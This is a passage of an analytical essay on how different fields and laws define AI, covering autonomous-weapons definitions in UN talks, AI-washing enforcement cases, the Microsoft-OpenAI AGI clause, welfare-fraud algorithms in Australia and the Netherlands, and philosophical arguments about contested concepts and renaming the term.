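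A semi-autonomous weapon can also become autonomous when it loses its radio link. Wood and colleagues discuss "last mile targeting", in which software takes over when a drone loses contact with its operator. The drone remains semi-autonomous if it keeps following a truck that the operator chose, but becomes autonomous if it starts looking for another. The 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons to prevent this change.

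### What governments agreed in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work by consensus, so one objection can block a text.

In September 2025, one of the most contested points was whether to add the word "identify" to a draft about weapons that can "select and engage" targets, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The addition narrows the definition, because a weapon that selects and engages a target identified by a person meets the shorter wording but arguably not the longer one. By December the longer wording was in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems), and it remained in the report that the group adopted on 4 September 2026.

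The table compares the draft with the wording adopted in 2026, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) analyses.

| Element | Draft of December 2025 | Text of September 2026 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the system | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components | A combination of weapons and components "operating together" | Loosely connected sensors may count |
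| Ability | It "can identify, select, and engage a target" | It is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | Little change in itself, but the chair stressed that capability governs the rest |
| Death | Not part of the main sentence | It engages the target "in a way that results in loss of life" | Weapons that can't kill are harder to include |
| Human role | No human operator intervenes in these tasks | No human being operating the system intervenes | Little or none |

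Aurel Sari, who wrote the analysis, thinks the change to the first element matters more than the group's chair acknowledged. Under the old wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, Sari argues, a network that uses different sensors from one day to the next to find, check and strike targets may have no fixed boundary. Sensors that are not weapons might then need the legal review that international law requires for new weapons. The chair said the new phrase has the same meaning and avoids terms that delegations understood differently.

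The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, also put an interpretation on record. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he explained that the definition does not depend on the purpose for which a system was designed, and that the group had considered proposals to include purpose but had not adopted them. The FDA takes the opposite approach, and both make sense. A company that gets clearance for one use breaks the rules if it markets the device for another, so the stated purpose constrains it. But an army could describe a gun as supervised and defensive, then switch it to automatic when the fighting started.

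He also explained that a system choosing its own targets within a class still falls within the definition, while a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. This is close to the Pentagon's distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and it has the same borderline cases.

The agreed sentence names no technique. Nigeria's delegate praised it as "technologically neutral", according to another United Nations transcript. At a later meeting, Russia instead spoke of weapons that use artificial intelligence and said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes to the text at the last minute.

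The definition still has no legal force. Turkey accepted it only as a description, and the text leaves room for later changes. On 21 November 2026 the treaty's review conference failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 working out an instrument, and that governments will then decide whether it should be binding. They may well reopen the definition once they know what obligations depend on it.

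Both the American and the UN definitions resemble the standard model, since they describe something that perceives, chooses and acts, regardless of how it works inside. They include the Phalanx, which doesn't adapt, so they conflict with Wang's definition, and with Floridi's, which requires learning. They also depart from the standard model, in which an agent is equally rational whether a person or a program picked the target, but that distinction is central for a soldier or a court.

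### AI washing

Companies often call a product "AI" to appeal to investors and customers. The label helps them when buyers assume that the software will do a job better or more cheaply than people can, and some companies have used it when the software did neither. Regulators call this AI washing. The table gives five American cases brought by the FTC, federal prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors.

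| Company | Claim | What the authorities found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' own data to help choose investments | It had not used the data that way | $225,000 penalty, March 2024 |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 penalty, March 2024 |
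| DoNotPay, an online legal service | Its "robot lawyer" could do a human lawyer's work | It had not tested whether the service performed as well as a lawyer | $193,000 payment, order final in February 2025 |
| Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company | Its voice system removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | SEC order without a fine, January 2025 |
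| Nate, a shopping app | Its AI completed online purchases without human intervention, except in unusual cases | Contractors did the work by hand | Criminal charges and an SEC suit against its founder, April 2025 |

The clearest example is Nate, an app whose founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million from investors. According to prosecutors, the app's actual automation rate was effectively zero, and workers at a call centre in the Philippines typed in the purchases.

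Shoppers got their goods whether software or people placed the orders, but investors had paid for a business in which the cost of each purchase would fall towards zero. With people typing in the orders, a thousand times as many orders would need roughly a thousand times as many workers. Presto's case is less extreme, because its system took some orders itself and many honest AI products have staff who step in when the software fails. The SEC objected to Presto's claim that people were no longer needed. It waived a fine partly because of Presto's poor finances and cooperation.

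None of these cases depended on a definition of AI, because the companies had made claims specific enough to check. DoNotPay did use software to produce legal documents, and the FTC's complaint was about how well the software worked. A vaguer claim would have been harder to challenge. A lender that calls its logistic regression "AI-powered" is telling the truth under the American statute of 2018 and most textbooks, and the supplier of the benefits program may be too. The wider the academic definition, the fewer claims to "use AI" are false under it, so a regulator has to ask what an ordinary investor would have understood.

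Critical data studies comes closest to this conception of AI, since its scholars treat AI partly as a market label and look for the workers behind it, an approach that suits Nate well. Guest's definition has the strange result that Nate would count as AI for the same reason as the Mechanical Turk, which could help the founder's legal defence.

### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI made money and rights depend on a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI in return for a share of its revenue and a licence to its technology. The licence excluded AGI, which OpenAI's charter defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it.

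The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

A system could meet one of the two descriptions and not the other. A machine that outperformed every scientist but cost more to run than anyone would pay would meet the charter's description and fail the financial test. A popular assistant that could do only office work might pass the test while falling far short of the charter's standard. Accountants can measure profit, which is an advantage in a contract, but the reported test depended on whether a system was *capable* of earning the money, so it still required a forecast. The company making the forecast stood to gain from deciding that the system was capable, since AGI would end its partner's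 access to its best technology.

Under a revised agreement in October 2025, OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had reached AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify its declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products ran to 2032 and included models developed after AGI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until the panel confirmed AGI, with the payments spread over a longer period. Microsoft could pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it had to stay under a computing limit well above what companies then used for training.

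The panel would have had a hard job, and each vote would have moved a large amount of money. Philosophers and scientists who already consider current AI generally intelligent would have voted yes, while others would have asked for abilities that the contract didn't mention.

In a joint statement of 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached were unchanged. On 27 April, they announced new terms. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison (2026), a programmer who quotes both announcements on his blog, took to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, reads the phrase the same way, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports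 that the clause is gone. The payment percentage stays the same, but total payments are capped. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, though not exclusively, and no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

The parties have replaced the definition of AGI with a date and a cap. STS scholars might call this closure, because the parties ended a dispute about what AGI is by changing the problem so that nobody had to define it. The charter's wording belongs with the human-behaviour definitions in Russell and Norvig's grid, because it compares machines with people at work. The reported profit test, like Legg and Hutter's scale, reduces every ability to one number. But Legg and Hutter wanted a number that depended only on the agent, and profit also depends on prices, competitors and electricity costs.

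## One practice under several definitions: automated checks on welfare claimants

Australia and two Dutch cities have used software to look for people who might be receiving benefits they aren't entitled to. The Australian software applied a fixed rule, while the Dutch software was trained on past investigations. How a government classifies such a program can affect who examines it and what they try to fix, but claimants have no say in the classification.

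### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia's benefits agency, Centrelink, assesses many payments each fortnight, using the earnings claimants report for that fortnight. The tax office holds separate records of their wages. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government automatically compared the two in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes the method.

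1. The program took a person's income from the tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights of the period under review.
2. It compared this assumed fortnightly income with the income the person had reported at the time.
3. If the comparison suggested an overpayment and the person supplied no further information, the government demanded the difference.

Suppose a student earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The student is entitled to the full benefit and owes nothing. But the program spreads the year's wages of A$20,800 evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives A$800 each. On that income the student should have received only A$150 a fortnight, so the program calculates an overpayment of A$350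 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$4,550 in all.

Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, which most of the people targeted by the scheme didn't have. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, which draws on an analysis for the public inquiry, reports that recipients of two benefits, Newstart and Youth Allowance, made up 75 per cent of those affected. Only 20 to 40 per cent of these recipients had earnings while receiving the benefit. Any wages the others had that year were earned when they were not receiving it, as the student's were.

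According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. During the case it admitted it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging. It agreed to withdraw them, refund the money and pay a further A$112 million. Some people who wrote to the court described thoughts of suicide, and a mother said her son had killed himself after receiving a demand for a debt she believed he didn't owe.

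A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, then examined how the scheme had come about. According to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025), lawyers for some claimants appealed against the 2021 settlement because of evidence that emerged later. In June 2026 a judge approved another A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million goes to about 125,000 people. The scheme was supposed to save money, but SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts its total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, about the sum of the withdrawn debts and the two settlements.

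### How two Dutch cities scored suspicion

Rotterdam has about 30,000 people on welfare. From 2017 to 2021 the city ranked them with a machine-learning model and investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores each year. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its training data. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the city trained the model on people it had already investigated, each labelled as fraud or no fraud.

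The model consists of 500 decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine tests to data about a person, such as their age or how long they have lived at an address, and produces a number. Each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and the program combines the numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The model could use 315 inputs, including language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

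To find out what raised a score, Braun and colleagues copied the training records, changed one trait in every copy and scored them again. People were about 2.2 times as likely to be in the high-risk group when their records showed poor Dutch as when they showed good Dutch. When several traits were changed together, migrant mothers were more than five times as likely as single Dutch men to be flagged. These tests show what the model responded to, but not whether it was wrong more often about migrants, because the city withheld the fraud labels.

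Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50 per cent more accurate than choosing people at random. A random sample had found some breach of the rules in about 21 per cent of cases. If "more accurate" refers to the share of investigations that find a breach, the model would have found one in about 32 of every 100. The training data also did not represent the city's claimants. Age was the most important input, but the data included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative set would have had about 880. The city suspended the model in 2021 after failing to remove the bias.

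Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model for choosing which new welfare applications to investigate. It used 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a model that lets staff see how each input affects a score, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

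Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares several measures of fairness for the first version of the model.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | What share of those flagged needed no investigation? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
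| False positive share | What share of the whole group did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Of those who needed no investigation, what share did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the second measure and non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose to equalise the false positive share so that each group would carry the same burden of needless investigations.

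That choice doesn't give innocent people an equal chance of being flagged. By these percentages, about 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants in this data needed no investigation, compared with about 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. If engineers adjusted the model until it wrongly flagged 137 per 1,000 in both groups, it would pass the city's test, but an applicant who had done nothing wrong would have a 26 per cent chance of being flagged if Dutch and 34 per cent if not. When the groups differ in this way, improving one measure generally worsens another.

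The city reweighted the training data so that problem cases among people with non-Western nationalities counted for less and their problem-free cases counted for more. This removed most of the gap on old applications. But in a live pilot of nearly 1,600 applications in 2023, Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than others, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men.

The model also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was no better at identifying the right ones. The city ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending about €500,000 plus €35,000 on consultants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It went back to using caseworkers, although its own test had shown that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

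### Three questions for each conception

Nobody seriously disputes that the Dutch models are AI, but people disagree about whether Robodebt was. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a technology lawyer saying it "was not technically an AI system". But when the commission reported, the Australian university RMIT advertised its "experts in AI bias" to journalists in *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) calls AI "a broad church" and treats automated decision-making as a subset of it, whereas the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* notes that automated decision-making is older than AI and includes traditional rule-based systems.

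The table puts the same three questions to the main conceptions. The entries apply their definitions to cases that their authors mostly never discussed.

| Conception | Is it AI? | What counts as the system? | What would count as fixing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | The Dutch models, yes. Robodebt is arithmetic | The program and its data | Fewer errors, more fairly distributed |
| Cognitive science (Guest) | Both, since each appears to do an official's thinking | The program and the officials it relieves | Officials who keep the skill to judge a claim |
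| STS | The label matters less than its effects | Software, caseworkers, letters and the rules for replying | Different practice around the output |
| Critical data studies | Both, on Alkhatib's definition | The records, and whoever controls them | Less surveillance, and a burden of proof that falls on the state |
| Capability-based law (EU) | The Dutch models, yes. Robodebt, almost certainly not | The software and its intended purpose | Testing, documentation and human oversight |
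| Decision-based law | The question doesn't arise | The software and the decision it feeds | Notice, explanation and a route to appeal |

The computer scientist's remedy suits Amsterdam, which needed better predictions and a fairer spread of mistakes, but it would have failed in Australia. If engineers had replaced averaging with a model that estimated each person's fortnightly income and was right about 90 per cent of the debts, the government would still have sent about 43,000 false demands. Even the correct demands would have been legally doubtful, because an estimate drawn from other people's records is weak evidence of what one person earned.

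In the full reasons for *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Justice Murphy (2021) declared a debt invalid if averaged tax data was the government's only evidence of the person's income. About 202,000 people in the class action had debts that officials worked out from payslips, bank statements and similar information. Murphy thought their claims were weak, and the 2021 settlement gave them nothing. So the government could question someone about a mismatch in the records, but could not treat the mismatch as proof of a debt.

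STS and critical data scholars would notice this sooner than an engineer would. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* explains that the scheme in effect moved the burden of proof from Centrelink to the claimant, who had to show that a debt from years earlier didn't exist. The same questions about power and proof apply in Rotterdam, where a high score exposed people to home visits although they had done nothing suspicious. But an investigator who asks only those questions might never discover that Amsterdam's correction had reversed the bias, because finding that out took a comparison of error rates.

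Medical researchers would separate these cases by how the programs were used. Smart Check was like a program that reorders a radiologist's queue, because a person investigated each flagged application before any refusal. Robodebt was closer to a program that makes the diagnosis itself, because it both calculated debts and issued demands for payment. It did much more damage than either Dutch model, although its rule was far simpler.

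The EU's AI Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would probably treat Smart Check as high-risk but not cover a European Robodebt. A law that defines its scope by the software's role in decisions easily covers Robodebt. The Dutch models are harder to classify because they selected people to investigate but made no decisions about benefits. A law that covers any result used as "a basis" for a decision would include them, but one that covers only software that replaces human judgement might not.

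Australian politicians have taken the decision-based approach. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on automated action by federal agencies. It would require agencies to assess risks, explain automated decisions and keep a person accountable, according to a machine-written summary on OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government is also preparing rules for automated decisions, with the Attorney-General leading the work.

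### Did the definition matter, or only the unlawful policy?

There is a strong case that definitions of AI had nothing to do with Robodebt. The government demanded money it had no right to, and clerks with calculators could have made the same demands more slowly. The Federal Court's summary doesn't mention AI, and neither do the recommendations in the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Thirteen of those recommendations concern government lawyers and their advice, and two concern automated decision-making.

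The Robodebt Royal Commission notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued for almost three more years. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that many tribunal decisions rejected averaging during that time. The commission sensibly wants agencies to publish the rules behind automated decisions, but critics already understood the averaging rule well enough.

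The explanation is right about the cause of the harm. Automation mattered mainly because it let the government make the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times without an official having to look at each case. The UNSW Allens Hub (2023), a group of technical and legal experts, told the commission that criteria for trustworthy automated systems would have prevented the harm. That may be true, but a firm legal opinion that ministers had to follow would also have prevented it.

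Amsterdam's project, though, failed because the model didn't work well or fairly enough, not because it was unlawful. The city's data protection officer and personal data commission had both approved the project. The choice of what to call the system does seem to have influenced which remedies people considered here. The team had set out to build a fair AI model, so it debated inputs, weights and error rates, and after the pilot some members wanted another year to refine the model.

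In 2022 the Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, had instead asked the city to stop scoring applicants. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some inputs at the council's request but went ahead with the model. When it later dropped the model, it treated the problem as over, although the bias it had measured in its caseworkers remained. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that by returning to caseworkers the city chose another biased process.

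This is only one city, and there is also a political explanation. The Dutch government fell in 2021 partly because an algorithm had led to false accusations of childcare-benefit fraud against parents, so a second biased algorithm was a much greater risk to officials than biased caseworkers were. But officials' fear also depended on whether a check was classified as an algorithm, since caseworkers' errors would have caused the same needless investigations.

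The order in which a mixed team asks its questions can change the result of a review. Suppose a data scientist, a lawyer, a caseworker and a claimants' representative are reviewing a new check for a benefits agency. If they first ask whether it is AI, they may class something like Robodebt as ordinary arithmetic and skip the review, and they may test something like Smart Check thoroughly without asking whether the agency should use it at all. Asking first what evidence the agency needs before it demands money would lead them to reject Robodebt before anyone looked at the code.

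For a screening tool, they would also need to know how often the existing caseworkers are wrong, how an investigation affects someone who has made no mistake, and what else the agency could do with the money. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised Amsterdam informally, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Such a program could use the same kind of model as Smart Check, and a computer scientist would classify both the same way, but a person it flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary offer of help instead of an investigation.

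## Whether one definition could serve every field

The technology lawyer denied that Robodebt was AI, while the university offered its AI experts to comment on it. Both may have agreed about every step of the calculation. If so, a shared definition would have ended their disagreement without changing anything for the people who had received a demand. Whether one definition could serve every field depends partly on how many disagreements about AI are only about what to call a system.

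### Banning the word

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it comes entirely from disagreement about what an expression means. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being to its north, then its east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel always faces him. The dispute ends once people distinguish the two meanings.

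Chalmers tests whether a dispute is only about words by banning the disputed word and asking both sides to state their views without it. If they still disagree about a sentence, and that disagreement was part of the original dispute, the dispute was about more than words.

Suppose an engineer calls the credit score AI because a program learned the weights from data, and a statistician says it isn't AI because logistic regression is an ordinary statistical method. If they stop using the word "AI", both will say that a program fitted a few weights to past loans and uses them to estimate the probability of default, and they will have nothing left to disagree about. Similarly, people who disagree about whether the chess program is AI can agree that it searches through moves and learns nothing from its games.

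Chalmers points out that the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between two people and a factual one between two others. If a journalist calls Robodebt AI because she thinks the software taught itself to spot fraud, and an engineer corrects her, they disagree about how the software worked, and they can find out who is right by reading the code.

Other disagreements remain after the ban. An STS scholar and a software engineer can describe the number-plate reader the same way and still disagree about whether to study the software or the officer at the roadside. They can at least use evidence to argue about that, such as what causes the wrong stops. A bank and a campaign group can agree on how a credit score works and disagree about whether the bank should have to test it for bias, or who should compensate an applicant it wrongly refused.

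The dispute about whether current systems are intelligent is partly about what the word means. If both sides stopped using "intelligent", one might say that a model could cope with a game invented yesterday, and the other might deny it. They could then test the model on such a game. Searle's Chinese room argument allows no such test, because the man in the room gives perfect answers. Searle and his opponents agree about the answers and the rule book but disagree about whether anything in the room understands Chinese. Chalmers argues that some concepts are so basic that disputes about them can't be restated in simpler terms, and understanding may be one of them.

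In law, nobody can set the word aside. Chalmers mentions the Monty Python sketch in which a man who has paid for an argument complains that he is getting only contradiction. Whether he got what he paid for depends on what the word "argument" means. Likewise, a bank's lawyer has to argue about the words "AI system" because they are in the statute. The legislators who chose those words could have first asked which lenders they wanted to test their software.

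### Is AI an essentially contested concept?

Some disputes about a word continue even after everyone understands its different meanings. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) argued that concepts such as art and democracy have no correct general use, and that using them properly "inevitably involves endless disputes". He thought the people in these disputes had respectable arguments and were not confused or dishonest, although no argument could settle the matter.

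His example is an imaginary game, something like skittles, with no scoring system and no referee. One team relies on fast bowling, while others rely on direction or spin. "The champions" are whichever team plays best. Each team's supporters believe that their own team does, and they try to persuade everyone else. They can't settle the dispute by counting points, because they disagree about what makes play good.

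Gallie set out conditions that such a concept has to meet. The table applies the main ones to AI.

| Condition | Does "AI" meet it? |
|---|---|
| It credits something with a valued achievement | In an advertisement, yes. In the EU's AI Act the label brings duties, and Alkhatib uses it as an accusation |
| The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole | Yes. Learning, reasoning, perceiving and acting are all candidates |
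| People can rank the parts differently without contradicting themselves | Yes. Wang puts adaptation first, and Russell and Norvig put successful action first |
| The achievement can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict | Yes. Few people in 1955 expected a machine that learned from most of the text on the web |
| Users know that others contest their use, and understand the others' criteria | Wang and his critics do. The Seattle officials who didn't count number-plate readers as AI were not contesting anyone's definition |
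| Users accept the authority of one original example | Some do |

The last condition answers an objection Gallie raises himself, that the teams may be playing different games under one name. He replies that they compete for the same championship if each developed its style by imitating and adapting the play of one earlier team, or one tradition of teams, that they all accept as showing how the game should be played.

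For many AI researchers, human intelligence is that example. Newell and Simon studied people solving problems, and Legg and Hutter began with psychologists' definitions. The word "intelligent" therefore looks essentially contested when applied to machines, and people may go on arguing about it however capable machines become. But Gallie's defence does not cover a statistician who counts firms and a historian who traces lithium from the mine, because they use one name for different things and are not arguing about what intelligence really is.

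*Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) describes AI using a looser idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein, that the things some concepts cover resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family, with no feature that all of them share. The five ordinary systems fit this quite well. The chatbot and the number-plate reader both learned from data, the credit score and the benefits program both affect what someone receives, and the benefits program and the chess program both follow instructions that people wrote.

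Sinha thinks the idea of family resemblance is useful to regulators, and cites the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who treats privacy as a cluster of different protections. The idea explains how people can use the word "AI" without a definition. But family resemblances have no natural limit. The benefits program resembles a tax spreadsheet, which resembles a pocket calculator, and an inspector has to decide which of them count as AI.

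### One definition for everyone

The communication researcher Homero Gil de Zúñiga and two colleagues tried to write a definition that every field could use. They had reviewed social science studies and found that authors often defined AI to suit the paper they were writing. Gil de Zúñiga explains in the interview *Is artificial intelligence defined the same way across disciplines?* (McVerry, 2024) that they define AI as the real-world capability of machines to "perform, task solve, communicate, interact and logically act akin to biological humans". They add two three-level scales, one for how well a system performs and one for how little human input it needs, which gives nine combinations.

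The scales could help explain why two studies seem to conflict. One study might find that people distrust a voice assistant, while another finds that they trust a news-writing program. A reader who knew that the assistant acted alone and that an editor checked the news program could see a possible reason for the difference.

Gil de Zúñiga's definition is less convincing. It compares machines with people, an approach that about two-thirds of the AI researchers in the 2019 survey did not prefer. It also requires machines to act both logically and like humans, although people often act illogically, and Russell and Norvig's grid exists largely to separate those two standards. The scales don't help decide whether something is AI, because a thermostat also does a task with little human input. Gil de Zúñiga says in the same interview that AI depends on what people can do with it, but his definition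 covers only what the machine can do. He calls it a starting point that others can complicate.

In *A.I. go by many names*, Johannes Dahlke, who studies how AI spreads through society, defines AI as digital systems that process inputs, "infer concepts" and generate outputs for some objective, with varying autonomy, and that people expect to automate human labour or augment human intelligence. He argues that a purely technical definition leaves a grey area and that comparison with people is subjective, so a definition should use each to make up for the other's weakness.

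Dahlke tests his idea on linear regression, which is related to the method behind the credit score but predicts a quantity instead of a probability. A program that fits a regression takes in data, reduces its errors and improves as the data grow, so it meets the usual criteria for machine learning. But it does not choose which variables go into the formula. Dahlke thinks that choosing them is part of learning a concept, as opposed to fitting a model that someone else designed. He admits that the distinction is less clear for logistic regression and for LASSO, a form of regression that drops variables that contribute little.

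Suppose one lender's analyst picks 12 of 200 inputs by judgement, and another lender uses LASSO, which picks the same 12. If both fit the weights to the same loans in the same way, they get identical formulas, and every applicant gets the same score from both. Dahlke's definition might still count only the second lender's formula as AI. The EU's definition has the same problem with the two versions of the benefits program.

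The purpose clause doesn't distinguish the two lenders, because both want to automate a clerk's work, as does anyone who sets up a spreadsheet. Dahlke calls his definition sociotechnical, but it covers much less than the term "sociotechnical system" covers in STS, where the system includes the clerk.

Both proposals could help researchers in similar fields compare their work, but neither could replace the other definitions, because a historian of computing and a legislator need definitions that cover different things.

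### Doing without the word

If no single definition works for every field, people could stop using the term "AI". Wood and colleagues recommend avoiding it as far as possible, because a criticism of one system often doesn't apply to another. They go through the kinds of AI that armed forces use or may soon use, including programs that suggest targets, control swarms of drones, plan supplies, develop tactics and handle paperwork. The objection to a drone that chooses whom to kill is that no person made the decision. Critics of Clearview AI's face recognition worry that it may match the wrong person and that the company may have broken the law by taking photographs from the web. None of these concerns applies to a program that schedules lorries.

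Wood and colleagues quote the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Armies debate particular weapons that need electricity, but not whether electricity itself is acceptable in war.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a similar point in a passage quoted in Language Log's *"AI" == "vehicle"?*. He borrows from Narayanan and Kapoor the example of a language whose only noun for transport is "vehicle", which its speakers use for bicycles, rockets and nuclear submarines. Almost anything they said about vehicles would be false of most vehicles.

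The comparison with vehicles supports adding narrower terms more than it supports dropping "AI". English has kept "vehicle" alongside "bicycle" and "submarine" because people need it for general rules, such as the one that every vehicle must stop at a red light. Similarly, a few statements are true of everything called AI, and a few rules are worth applying to all of it. An office might, for example, require staff to tell a manager before buying any AI.

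In 2022 Georgetown's privacy center went further than Wood and colleagues and stopped using "machine learning" as well as "AI". It committed to describing how each technology works, naming the companies responsible and attributing actions to people rather than machines. Instead of writing that face recognition uses AI, its staff could write that companies train programs on huge collections of photographs to match faces. This is close to Suchman's advice, and the main drawback for a small organisation is having to write some longer sentences.

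Dropping the general term "AI" would cause more problems for a government. A city that asks its departments to list their face recognition, number-plate readers and chatbots will learn only about those three technologies. If it asks about "AI", a department may mention a system the city hadn't thought of, though this might not have worked in Seattle. Even Wood and colleagues need a definition of AI to state which military systems their article covers.

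Dahlke objects that language is collective, so a word this popular won't disappear just because some scholars avoid it. He adds that umbrella terms let social scientists study large changes, such as the effect of AI on a whole economy. An economist who added up the effects of many separately named techniques would probably still need a name for the total.

### Renaming it

President Donald Trump wants to rename artificial intelligence. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces the idea to July 2025, when Trump said he couldn't stand the name because the technology was not artificial. Trump announced the new term, "Super Intelligence", in a speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026. A week later, an executive order directed federal agencies to use it, or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI".

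A new name has some merit. Herbert Simon also thought that "artificial" sounded pejorative. According to the order, today's most advanced systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. That is true of models that have proved theorems no person could prove.

The order's definition covers far more than those models. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Super Intelligence means whatever an existing federal statute calls artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This is almost exactly the OECD's 2019 wording. The credit score therefore counts as Super Intelligence, and the benefits program probably does too. The term "Super Intelligence" exaggerates what such programs do even more than "artificial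 intelligence" did.

The new name was also already a term of art, according to Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026), and AI companies typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. The day after Trump's speech, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that two members of Congress wanted to ban superintelligence. Under the older meaning, the ban would stop one kind of very advanced AI, but under the executive order's definition it would cover credit scores.

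Other officials have refused to follow. Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would use "SI" only for a language model that had reached or nearly reached superintelligence. Some of Trump's allies in industry adopted the term, including Elon Musk, who said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit. Giella found both terms in use at federal agencies in December. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence", but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

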